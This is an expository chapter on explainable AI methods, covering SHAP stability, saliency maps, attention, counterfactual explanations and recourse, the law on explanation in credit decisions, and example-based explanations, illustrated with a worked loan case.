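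Small changes in Shapley values can reorder features whose values are close. When all eight kinds of applicant are equally common in the background, Ana's missed payment gets −15 and her savings get −12.5. If the background is instead a random sample of 100 applicants that includes 56 people with savings, half of them high earners, and 46 people with a clean record, her savings get −14 and the missed payment gets −13.8. A letter from the bank that names only the main reason would then name her savings instead of the missed payment.

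A test of stability therefore has to compare rankings as well as amounts. Almost none of the runs differed by more than the study's benchmark on a standard measure of distance between two sets of attributions. Explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was confident.

Summarising the background data as a few typical cases made the runs agree more, but it also slightly changed what they were calculating. On the larger credit dataset, the top three features often differed from those obtained with the full data. Hwang and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation and reporting the spread. The original version of TreeSHAP draws no random samples, so it gives the same values each time for the same model.

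Retraining the model can also change an explanation. The new explanation may still be faithful, because the retrained model may use different features. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared 100 models trained to predict credit-card default. The most and least important features kept stable ranks, but one in the middle had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

Correlated features are especially likely to swap places in the ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on breast-cancer data and compared how they ranked two measurements of cell nuclei, perimeter and area, which had a correlation of 0.98. The order flipped in 48% of comparisons, about as often as it would by chance. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), the top five features overlapped by 0.80 and 0.76 between retrained versions of two tree-based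 models, but by only 0.38 between versions of a neural network. This means that two versions of the neural network typically shared two or three of their top five features.

Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement on small datasets, while SHAP's sampling caused more on large ones. A bank with many thousands of past loans might therefore get steadier explanations from a larger background sample, while a small lender would first need to check whether its models agree with each other.

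## Highlighting the parts of an image or text that matter

Shapley values suit models with a modest number of features that each mean something, such as income, but they suit images and text less well. A photograph of only 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a reader. A word means more than a pixel, but its meaning depends on the words around it, as when "bad" follows "not". Shapley values also require a lot of computation for inputs this large. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that replacing the pixels of that small photograph one at a time, in a single order, takes 10,000 runs of the network, and Shapley values average over many orders.

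Methods for images and text usually show attributions as highlighting, so readers can look for patterns instead of reading thousands of numbers. On an image, this highlighting is called a *saliency map*. Many of these methods save time by using the network's internals.

### Following the gradient

The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope measures how fast the score changes when that input changes very slightly and the others stay the same. If the loan model's features could take any value between 0 and 1, the gradient for Ana would be +20 for income, +30 for savings and −30 for the missed payment. LIME gave the same numbers when it compared her only with applicants who differed in one feature.

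In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the gradient to make saliency maps. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, can find the slopes for every pixel in one backward pass. Each pixel has a slope for each of its red, green and blue values, and the map shows the steepest of the three, ignoring its sign. The brighter a pixel is on the map, the more a small change to it would affect the score.

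The highlighted pixels often lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, although their network had learned only from image labels, not object positions. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which did train on positions.

Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the slopes can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their method adds random noise to the image, makes a map, repeats this n times and averages the maps:

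SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is the ordinary gradient map. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and increasing the number of copies beyond 50 made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye, because nobody knows what the correct map is. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide accurate information. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that some of the noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, which introduces new noise into the map.

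### When the gradient is zero

A gradient can also miss an input that matters. Suppose a network recognises zebras from two signals, stripes (s) and a mane (m), each between 0 and 1:

Score = min(60s + 20m, 40)

For a photograph with both signals at 1, the sum is 80, so the score is capped at 40. A slight change to either signal doesn't change the score, so both slopes are zero and the function is *saturated*, or flat. Yet without stripes the score would fall to 20.

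Sundararajan and colleagues deal with this by starting from a reference case, such as a black image, and gradually turning it into the real one. Their method, *integrated gradients*, averages the slopes along the way and multiplies each average by the total change in that input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, x is the case, x′ is the reference and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the case. If the zebra's reference has neither signal, the sum reaches the cap halfway along the path. The slope for stripes is 60 in the first half and 0 in the second, so stripes get 30. The mane gets 10 in the same way, and the two add up to the score of 40. For a real network, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

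With the 50-point reference from the previous section, integrated gradients give Ana the same attributions as Shapley values. The two methods can differ on other functions. For example, when a score is the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 in the reference and are 1 and 3 in the case being explained, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Like Shapley's defenders, they argued from axioms that their method was unique in its class. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and that new sets of axioms can repair those claims.

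As with Ana's savings, an input that matches the reference gets no credit. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black counts as zero, a map made by multiplying slopes by pixel values will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network correctly recognises the ball.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, highlights regions instead of pixels. It works with convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a *feature map* that records where it responded and how strongly. Filters in late layers tend to respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and their maps still show where those things are. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer:

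1. For a chosen class, such as "cat", it calculates how the class score would change with each value in each feature map.
2. It averages these slopes over each feature map k, which gives the map a weight, αₖ.
3. It multiplies each feature map Aₖ by its weight, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero:

Grad-CAM = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Suppose one feature map responds to stripes and has a weight of 2 for "cat", while another responds to dogs' faces and has a weight of −3. At a spot where the stripe map has a value of 5 and the dog map has a value of 2, the weighted sum is 4, so Grad-CAM highlights it. If the values are 1 and 4 instead, the sum is −10, and Grad-CAM doesn't highlight the spot.

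In a picture of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for the label "cat" and the dog for the label "dog". But in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map was only 14 × 14 squares, too coarse to show which details of the cat mattered. They therefore multiplied it by the map from *guided backpropagation*, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided backpropagation gives sharp maps, but they look nearly the same for the cat and the dog. The combined method, Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the cat's stripes and ears.

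### Randomising the network

A saliency map may reveal nothing about the network, even if it looks convincing because it is sharp and highlights the right object. An edge detector, which traces sudden changes in brightness without using a trained model, produces output that looks much like some saliency maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed two tests that do not rely on appearance.

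The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. The second trains a new network on the training images with their labels shuffled. That network can memorise its training images but does no better than chance on new ones. A map that depends on what the network learned should change in both tests.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed a test of whether their maps change when a network's weights are randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, as their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. A developer could not use such a map to find a fault in a network, since an untrained network would produce almost the same one.

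In one example using integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values soon bore no relation to the original. The outline remained because the method multiplies the slopes by the image itself. Someone who looked only at the brightness of the map could mistake a random network's explanation for a real one.

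Later work showed that a method can also fail the comparison with a random network because of the images used in the test. When a photograph contains a single object, the maps for a trained and a random network may both trace that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these tasks. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network.

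Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems with these tests. First, a map of pure noise scores very well because random patterns don't resemble each other, which favours noisy methods such as plain gradients. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation, even though the test penalises maps for staying similar.

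Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of images and checked how well each method's map matched the effect on the score. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than plain gradients or integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues still accept that a good map should depend on the network's weights. Their results are evidence against ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights change, and against discarding a method for one failure.

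Researchers continue to use the tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran them and found that, for images, the maps from all methods that leave gradients unmodified changed when the weights were randomised. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted both tests to networks that locate objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used weight randomisation to check the maps of a new image classifier.

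### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers have also highlighted words by their attention weights, assuming that the weights show the reasons for a prediction. The weights add up to 1, and the network uses them to average its internal descriptions of the words.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, expected attention to agree with other measures of a word's importance. They tested this on recurrent networks, which read a text in order and carry information from word to word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and one such measure, gradients, averaged only 0.37, where 1 would mean that both ranked the words in the same order. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the correlation is lower in the recurrent network because its representation of one word may contain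 information from all the others.

Jain and Wallace changed a network's attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. In a review that called a film "a waste of time", the network gave a high weight to "waste". They found very different weights that emphasised "was" but produced the same strongly negative prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically moved the prediction by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either is misleading.

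Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the correlations but objecting to the swapped weights. A network learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them separately for each review, by shuffling or by an automated search. Nobody had shown that a trained network would ever produce the replacement weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

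For a fairer test, they trained entire networks to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention. On film reviews, the imitator was as accurate as the original, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1) of 0.905 against 0.902, though its attention differed less from the original's than Jain and Wallace's swapped weights had.

They then gave each network's attention weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. This model scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and only 0.700 with the imitator's. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter in a review. But on two sets of news articles, networks with equal weights did almost as well as those with learned attention, so the attention weights could explain little in those cases.

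Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their imitator models, which make similar predictions with different attention weights, are a problem for anyone who wants attention to give the only true explanation of a prediction. As with the bank's formula and the scorecard that makes identical decisions, each model needs its own explanation. Attention is a reasonable first guess at which words matter, but a developer who wants to know whether "waste" drove a prediction should delete the word and run the network again.

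Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance. They concluded from experiments with people that attention was still unsuitable for increasing trust and reliance. However, an explanation can be accurate without increasing either. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged the dispute unlikely to end soon. The two 2019 studies based their conclusions on recurrent networks, so their numbers do not carry over directly to current language models, which stack many layers of attention.

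### What people do with saliency maps

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, more than half of which used Grad-CAM. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without maps, 55.3% found a benefit, 29.8% found harm and 70.2% found no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report different results for different conditions.

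The effect of the maps depended heavily on whether the AI was right, and on the task. Maps usually helped people more when the AI was wrong if they were judging the AI, for example by predicting its answers, but helped people classify images themselves only when it was right. In one medical study, maps helped doctors recognise a disease but also led them to diagnose disease in normal images.

The features of the maps mattered much less. People who guessed ages from photographs of faces did as well with distorted maps as with normal ones. In another study, clear and well-placed maps made people agree with the AI whether or not it was correct. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), the journal version of the review, concludes that AI accuracy "strongly modulated the outcomes" while features of the explanation had surprisingly little impact.

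In Müller's review, 52.9% of the studies found differences between explanation methods and only 20.6% found that AI accuracy mattered. These figures don't show that the method matters more, because, as Müller points out, most studies compared methods, sometimes including other kinds of explanation, whereas few varied accuracy. The review did not pool effect sizes, and only about half of the studies reported a statistical analysis, so it doesn't show how much more accuracy matters than the explanation method.

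Müller argues that the results are mixed because a map shows where the network found its evidence but not what it found there. The location is enough to reveal that a classifier relies on the background, like the one that recognised wolves by the snow. Maps also helped people learn to tell similar leaves apart. But when a network kept confusing two similar species of fox, the maps for its right and wrong answers looked almost identical and did not help people predict which species it would choose.

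## Saying what would have changed the decision

A saliency map shows which parts of the input affected a network's output, but a refused applicant usually wants to know what would have changed the decision. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a changed version of the case that would have received a different decision. Two short ones apply to Ana's case. She would have got the loan if she had had savings, or if she had not missed the payment. Either change would have brought her score to exactly 60, but building savings is the only one she can still make.

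Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining automated decisions with such statements. By their definition, the explanation lists the features that led to the score and gives other values that would have changed it if everything else had stayed the same. This does not require the company to reveal how its model works or the applicant to understand it. Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time, but the best counterfactual for one of these purposes is often useless for another.

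### Searching for the nearest different case

Training a model means adjusting its weights to fit the data. To find a counterfactual, the algorithm leaves the weights alone and adjusts the case. It solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, x is the original case, x′ is the changed case and y′ is the score wanted. The first term penalises a score that misses the target, and the second penalises large changes. The algorithm raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, because one search can get stuck on a poor solution. The different results can serve as alternatives.

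The distance d adds up the changes to all the features:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people's values for feature k typically lie from the median. Dividing by it makes a change in a feature count for less if that feature varies a lot between people. Adding absolute rather than squared differences also tends to concentrate the change in a few features.

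Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters, using a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for changes to these inputs that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distances, one solution raised a student's grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the distance above, the solutions kept the grade averages the same and changed the exam scores. For the two Black students, they also changed the student's race to white, which exposed a bias in the network.

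This distance fails for yes-or-no features like those in the loan model. If 60% of applicants have no savings, the median is no savings and most applicants are at zero distance from it, so the formula divides by zero. A simple alternative is to count the features that differ, which puts both of Ana's counterfactuals at a distance of 1.

The squared penalty also causes trouble. If the target is 60, it penalizes Dan's score of 90 as much as Ana's 30, although the bank approved Dan.

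### Few, realistic and varied changes

DiCE, short for diverse counterfactual explanations, looks for several counterfactuals at once. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, reasoned that a person with several options is more likely to find one that is practical. For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ, DiCE minimises

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

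The loss is zero once a score is safely past the threshold, so going further past it adds no penalty. K is a table of similarities with entries 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and its determinant, det(K), grows as the counterfactuals become less alike. Two identical suggestions give a determinant of 0. For Ana, "have savings" and "have no missed payment" differ in two features, so their similarity is 1/3 and the determinant is 1 − 1/9 = 0.89. Replacing the second suggestion with "have savings and no missed payment" would lower it to 0.75.

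After generating counterfactuals, DiCE keeps the number of changes small by undoing small numerical changes one at a time, as long as the decision stays favourable. Users can also set limits, such as a maximum income, or list the features that may change.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets. Nearly all its suggestions were distinct and changed the decision, even when it produced ten at once. Because they were chosen to be varied, they were also further from the original cases than suggestions from methods that ignored diversity. Some were of little practical use. One suggestion for earning over $50,000 was to attend professional school, work longer hours and get married. Marriage was probably included because married people in the data had higher incomes.

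A search can also reject changed cases that are unlike any real ones. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) writes this as a constraint x′ ∈ P, where P might be the region in which real cases are common. This would exclude the impossible applicants that LIME can create, whose monthly and yearly incomes don't match. But a person may still be unable to bring about a realistic case. For example, an applicant can't simply choose to have a higher credit score, though many people have one.

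### Changes that a person can make

*Recourse* is a change that the affected person can make in order to get a better decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, search over actions instead of changed cases:

minimise cost(a; x) so that f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

Here a is the change and A(x) is the set of changes open to this person. Age can't fall, a degree can't disappear and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. For linear models, a solver either finds the easiest change that would reverse the decision or proves that none exists. This took under a tenth of a second in the experiments. The proof matters because a search that finds nothing may have missed an answer. In the loan model, an applicant with a low income can score at most 50, so she has no recourse if she cannot raise her income.

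The method can produce a list of options, called a *flipset*, by repeating the search and each time excluding the combination of features it has just used. The list is only as sensible as the model and the permitted actions. One option for an applicant in a German credit dataset was to borrow $912 instead of $7,432, repay it in 7 months instead of 36, and get a telephone.

Ustun and colleagues also used the solver to audit whole models. On data about 30,000 credit-card customers, they fitted versions of a model that used fewer and fewer features. Accuracy hardly changed, but some people lost all recourse because one feature recorded whether they had *ever* defaulted. Recording only recent defaults would restore their recourse. The same change would help Ana, since her missed payment would eventually stop counting.

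Another test compared a model trained on all ages with one trained without anyone under 35. To get approved, the typical refused young adult had to move some feature by at least 14 percentiles under the first model and at least 66 under the second.

Sometimes the easiest change is to give the bank more information. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) presents a method for applicants who have supplied only part of their data. The method chooses what to ask for next by weighing how much each item would add to the explanation against its cost. On seven datasets, it needed far fewer features than existing methods at similar accuracy, and its suggestions were easier to act on.

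### When one change causes another

These searches treat features as independent, but changing one thing in life often changes others. Karimi and colleagues imagine an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The bank approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

She reaches only $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual would tell her to earn $100,000 or to have $30,000 in the bank. But suppose that people save 30% of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + u, where u covers everything else that affects a person's balance. The effect of a raise then takes three steps to work out:

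1. Find her own u from the present figures: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500.
2. Set the new salary, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate the balance: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

Her total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough, although the extra savings will take time to build up. Karimi and colleagues work out each action's side effects in this way and search for the action that takes the least effort. Side effects can also cancel a benefit. A farmer who moves a rice paddy uphill for a better yield also makes it colder, so the yield may not improve.

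In an example from German credit data, the ordinary method's suggestion for a 32-year-old man was to wait six years. The causal method's suggestion was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 refused applicants, the ordinary suggestions required on average 39% more change for one type of model and 65% more for another. These figures depend on measuring each change relative to the feature's range, and on causal equations that the team estimated by linear regression.

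Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left causes out, arguing that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to lay people, and that a counterfactual can be useful without one. The last point is true if the aim is to understand a past decision, since the counterfactual describes only the model. But once a bank presents it as advice, it becomes a prediction of what will happen if the person follows it, and the bank needs at least a rough idea of what causes what.

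### What the applicant takes for granted

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

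She assumes that saving more than $14,000 can't hurt, so she expects approval at $16,000 too, but the bank has told her only about $14,000. A model made of many decision trees can approve her at one balance and reject her at a higher one. She also assumes that the advice will still hold when she has saved the money, when she will be two years older and earning more. The bank's statement about $14,000 can be true even if both assumptions are wrong. Günther and colleagues want providers to state on an *explanation card* which other changes leave the advice valid.

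The bank may also have changed its model by then. Savings would bring Ana to exactly 60, so if the bank raises its threshold by even one point while she is saving, it will refuse her again. A search could aim for a few points above the threshold, but Ana could not gain more points without undoing the missed payment. The bank could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, add that these methods use only the training data to compare how difficult changes are. The median absolute deviation measures how much incomes differ between people, not how hard it is for one person to earn more. Ustun and colleagues use percentiles instead and treat changes near the top as harder. In one of their formulas, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile counts as about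 6.6 times as hard as moving from the 50th to the 55th. But moving between the same two percentiles counts as equally hard for income and savings unless an expert specifies otherwise.

The methods also assume that a feature matters only for this decision. A better-paid job might get an applicant a loan but leave her without time to care for a parent. To choose advice that suits her, the bank would have to ask much more about her private life, which she may not want. If it does not ask, it decides for her which options she sees.

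### What the law requires

Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding introductory passage. Other lawyers found such a right in Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

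The EU's Court of Justice adopted the broader reading in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complex formula would not be sufficient. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or regulator must see it and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

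Three other laws also cover loans:

| Law | What the applicant can ask for | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles used on her data | Counterfactuals, with a plain account of the features used |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | The logic and risks of an automated credit assessment and its effect on the decision, and a review by a person | A readable model, or attributions and counterfactuals that an officer can go through with her |
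| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | A description of the bank's procedure, with attributions or a sufficient reason |
| US Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for a refusal | Attributions |

The rules in the Consumer Credit Directive have applied since 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, but only where other EU law does not already give the same right. The Digital Omnibus amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and those for credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027.

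US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under Regulation B, they can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons. One method it describes picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. Another compares the applicant with everyone who applied. These two reference cases give Ana different letters. Ben and Carla both just passed, and if applicants like Ben are as common as applicants like Carla, Ana's savings and her missed payment each get −15. When she is compared with all eight kinds of applicant, the missed payment comes first.

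Neither letter would tell her that savings alone are enough. Ustun and colleagues suggest adding a flipset to the notice. Barocas and colleagues point out that principal reasons and counterfactuals have the same weakness, which is that both show the applicant only a few features and the lender chooses which ones.

No explanation method meets these duties by itself. The system's role in the bank's procedure, for example, is a fact about the bank, not the model. Sovrano and colleagues gave DiCE 5 out of 5 for naming only features that affect the result, but 1 for stability, compared with 4 for SHAP. DiCE starts from random points, so the same applicant could get different advice on different days.

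Lawyers and developers also expect different things from an explanation. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber (2026) call this a "translation gap" in the title of their review of research on the EU right to explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* reports that tax lawyers found the output of technical methods completely unlike the explanations they normally worked with. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) studied what legal experts expect under the GDPR and lists questions for lawyers to settle, including how people can contest an explanation and how much transparency is enough.

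### Can a counterfactual help someone contest a decision?

Suppose the missed payment in Ana's file is a clerk's mistake. The explanation "Without the missed payment, you would have got the loan" would alert her to it. A search for recourse leaves out anything she cannot change, so it would instead give her "With savings, you would have got the loan." She might then spend a year saving to make up for a mistake she doesn't know about.

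Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that this conflict is general. Recourse is meant to help a person get a better outcome in future, and it treats the current decision as sound. To contest a decision, a person needs information that shows a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. This information is often about features like race or age, which practical advice omits because nobody can change them. The company and the applicant also have opposing interests. Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, so the company can pick one that gives the applicant nothing to complain about.

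One of their examples is the real case of Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder. Employers rejected him for low-skill jobs after he took personality tests. The useful counterfactual is that he would have got an interview if his test result had been better. That is not enough, because he must also show that his illness affected the result and had little bearing on the work. His earlier job reports supported him on the second point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such evidence.

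Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With three such features there are seven combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he ate meat. The link between a vegan diet and fatigue is reasonable, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the link probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows how his diet and his disorder each affect his iron levels, and that the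 model's prediction rests on this link.

To find errors in the data, Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct, which is simpler than any explanation method. Wachter and colleagues had hoped that counterfactuals would guide people to such errors, but a counterfactual can do this only if it happens to name the incorrect entry.

For the other cases, Huang and Grote propose letting people repeatedly put their own what-if questions to the model. Ana would need to ask only what would have happened without the missed payment and what would have happened with savings. This would remove the main weakness of the single explanation, which is that the bank chooses the counterfactual and can steer her towards the answer it prefers.

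The number of questions must be limited, because enough answers would let someone copy the model or infer private information about others. A model with 87 yes-or-no features allows thousands of changes to one or two of them, so an applicant with ten questions needs to know which ones to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with a headache who knows all her habits but not which of them matter. They suggest that case workers with legal and statistical training could help people choose their questions, as a doctor would. They argue from examples and did not test the scheme with applicants. They also leave open how much such help should be allowed to cost.

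## Explaining by similar cases and by human concepts

A bank can also explain a decision using real people from its records, whereas a counterfactual describes an applicant who may not exist. A *similar past case* shows how the bank treated someone like Ana and how that loan turned out. A *prototype* shows what a typical refused applicant looks like. An *influential training case* is a past loan that the model was trained on and without which it would have scored Ana differently.

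### Similar past cases

Case retrieval searches the records for the cases closest to the new one. For the fraud model, Mestre and colleagues suggest showing an analyst the most similar fraudulent transactions and the most similar legitimate ones, so the analyst can compare the new transaction with both groups. They expect the search to take about 60 milliseconds.

The result depends on how the search measures distance. If it counts the features that differ, Ana has three equally close neighbours: Ben, Carla, and a low earner with no savings and a missed payment. The bank approved Ben and Carla, so an officer might conclude that Ana's refusal was a mistake. If the search compares scores instead, the low earner is closest, at 20 points from Ana compared with 30 for Ben and Carla, and the bank refused him too. A search that counts features would also give weight to an applicant's district, which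 the model ignores.

An explanation that uses similar cases needs to measure similarity as the model does. For a neural network, developers usually compare the activity of a late layer, the numbers from which the network computes its answer. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) shows how far a model's measure can differ from visible similarity. Koh and Liang trained two models to tell dogs from fish and estimated which training images had most affected each answer. In a model that compares pixels, these were images with similar pixels, but in a deep network pixel distance was a poor guide, and some of the images that most helped it recognise a fish were of dogs.

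Even a close match in the model's own terms doesn't show what caused the decision, unless the model decides by looking up similar cases. The choice of matches can also mislead. If 10 of the 20 earlier applicants like Ana repaid and 10 defaulted, a search that returns three of them could return only defaulters, so an officer needs the overall counts as well as the examples. Privacy also limits this method, since a bank can't show Ana other customers' files.

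### Prototypes and criticisms

Prototypes summarise a whole class, so they are misleading about its unusual members. If most refused applicants have low incomes, the prototypes will be low earners, and a reader may conclude that the bank never refuses anyone with a high income. *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) therefore adds *criticisms*, cases that the prototypes represent badly. The method chooses prototypes whose distribution is close to that of the data, then looks for the cases where the two distributions differ most. Ana would probably be among the criticisms.

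The image networks that Rudin recommends build prototypes into the model itself. One of them is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). It identifies a bird in three steps:

1. It divides the photograph into a grid and describes each patch with a list of numbers.
2. It compares every patch with each prototype, which is a list of the same length, and keeps the similarity of the best match.
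3. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species.

During training, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real picture of its species, so the network can display that patch to the user. If a bird's head has a similarity of 4 to a sparrow prototype with a weight of 1.2, the match adds 4.8 points to the sparrow score.

That sum is exact, but the network's measure of similarity may not match a person's. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, found that specially designed changes to an image, and even the marks left by JPEG compression, could produce matches that made no sense to a viewer. A user who sees two red-crowned heads will probably assume that the network matched their colour, but it may have matched their texture. A developer can check by changing only the colour and measuring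 how far the similarity falls.

### Estimating the effect of one training case

To find out how much one past loan affected a prediction, the bank could remove it, retrain the model and compare. Doing this for every loan would take too long. Koh and Liang estimate the result with an *influence function*, a technique from statistics:

change in loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training cases, z is the case removed and x is the case explained. L is the *loss*, a penalty for a wrong prediction, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. H, the *Hessian*, measures how sharply the average loss curves, and so how strongly the other cases limit how far the parameters move. The formula estimates how far the parameters would move without z, and how much that would change the loss on x. A positive result means that z helped, because the prediction would be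 worse without it.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, the estimated chance that an applicant like Ana repays. It learns from the 20 earlier loans, with a loss of ½(y − θ)², where y is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default. Half were repaid, so θ is 0.5. For a repaid loan, the gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and H is 1. Removing one repaid loan should change θ by −0.5/20 = −0.025, to 0.475. Retraining without it gives 9/19, or about 0.474.

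If a new applicant repays, her gradient is also −0.5. The formula predicts that the removal would raise the loss on her case by (1/20) × 0.25 = 0.0125, and the true increase is 0.0135. The estimate is less accurate when each case has more weight. With four loans, two of them repaid, the formula gives a repayment rate of 37.5% after the removal, while the correct rate is 33.3%.

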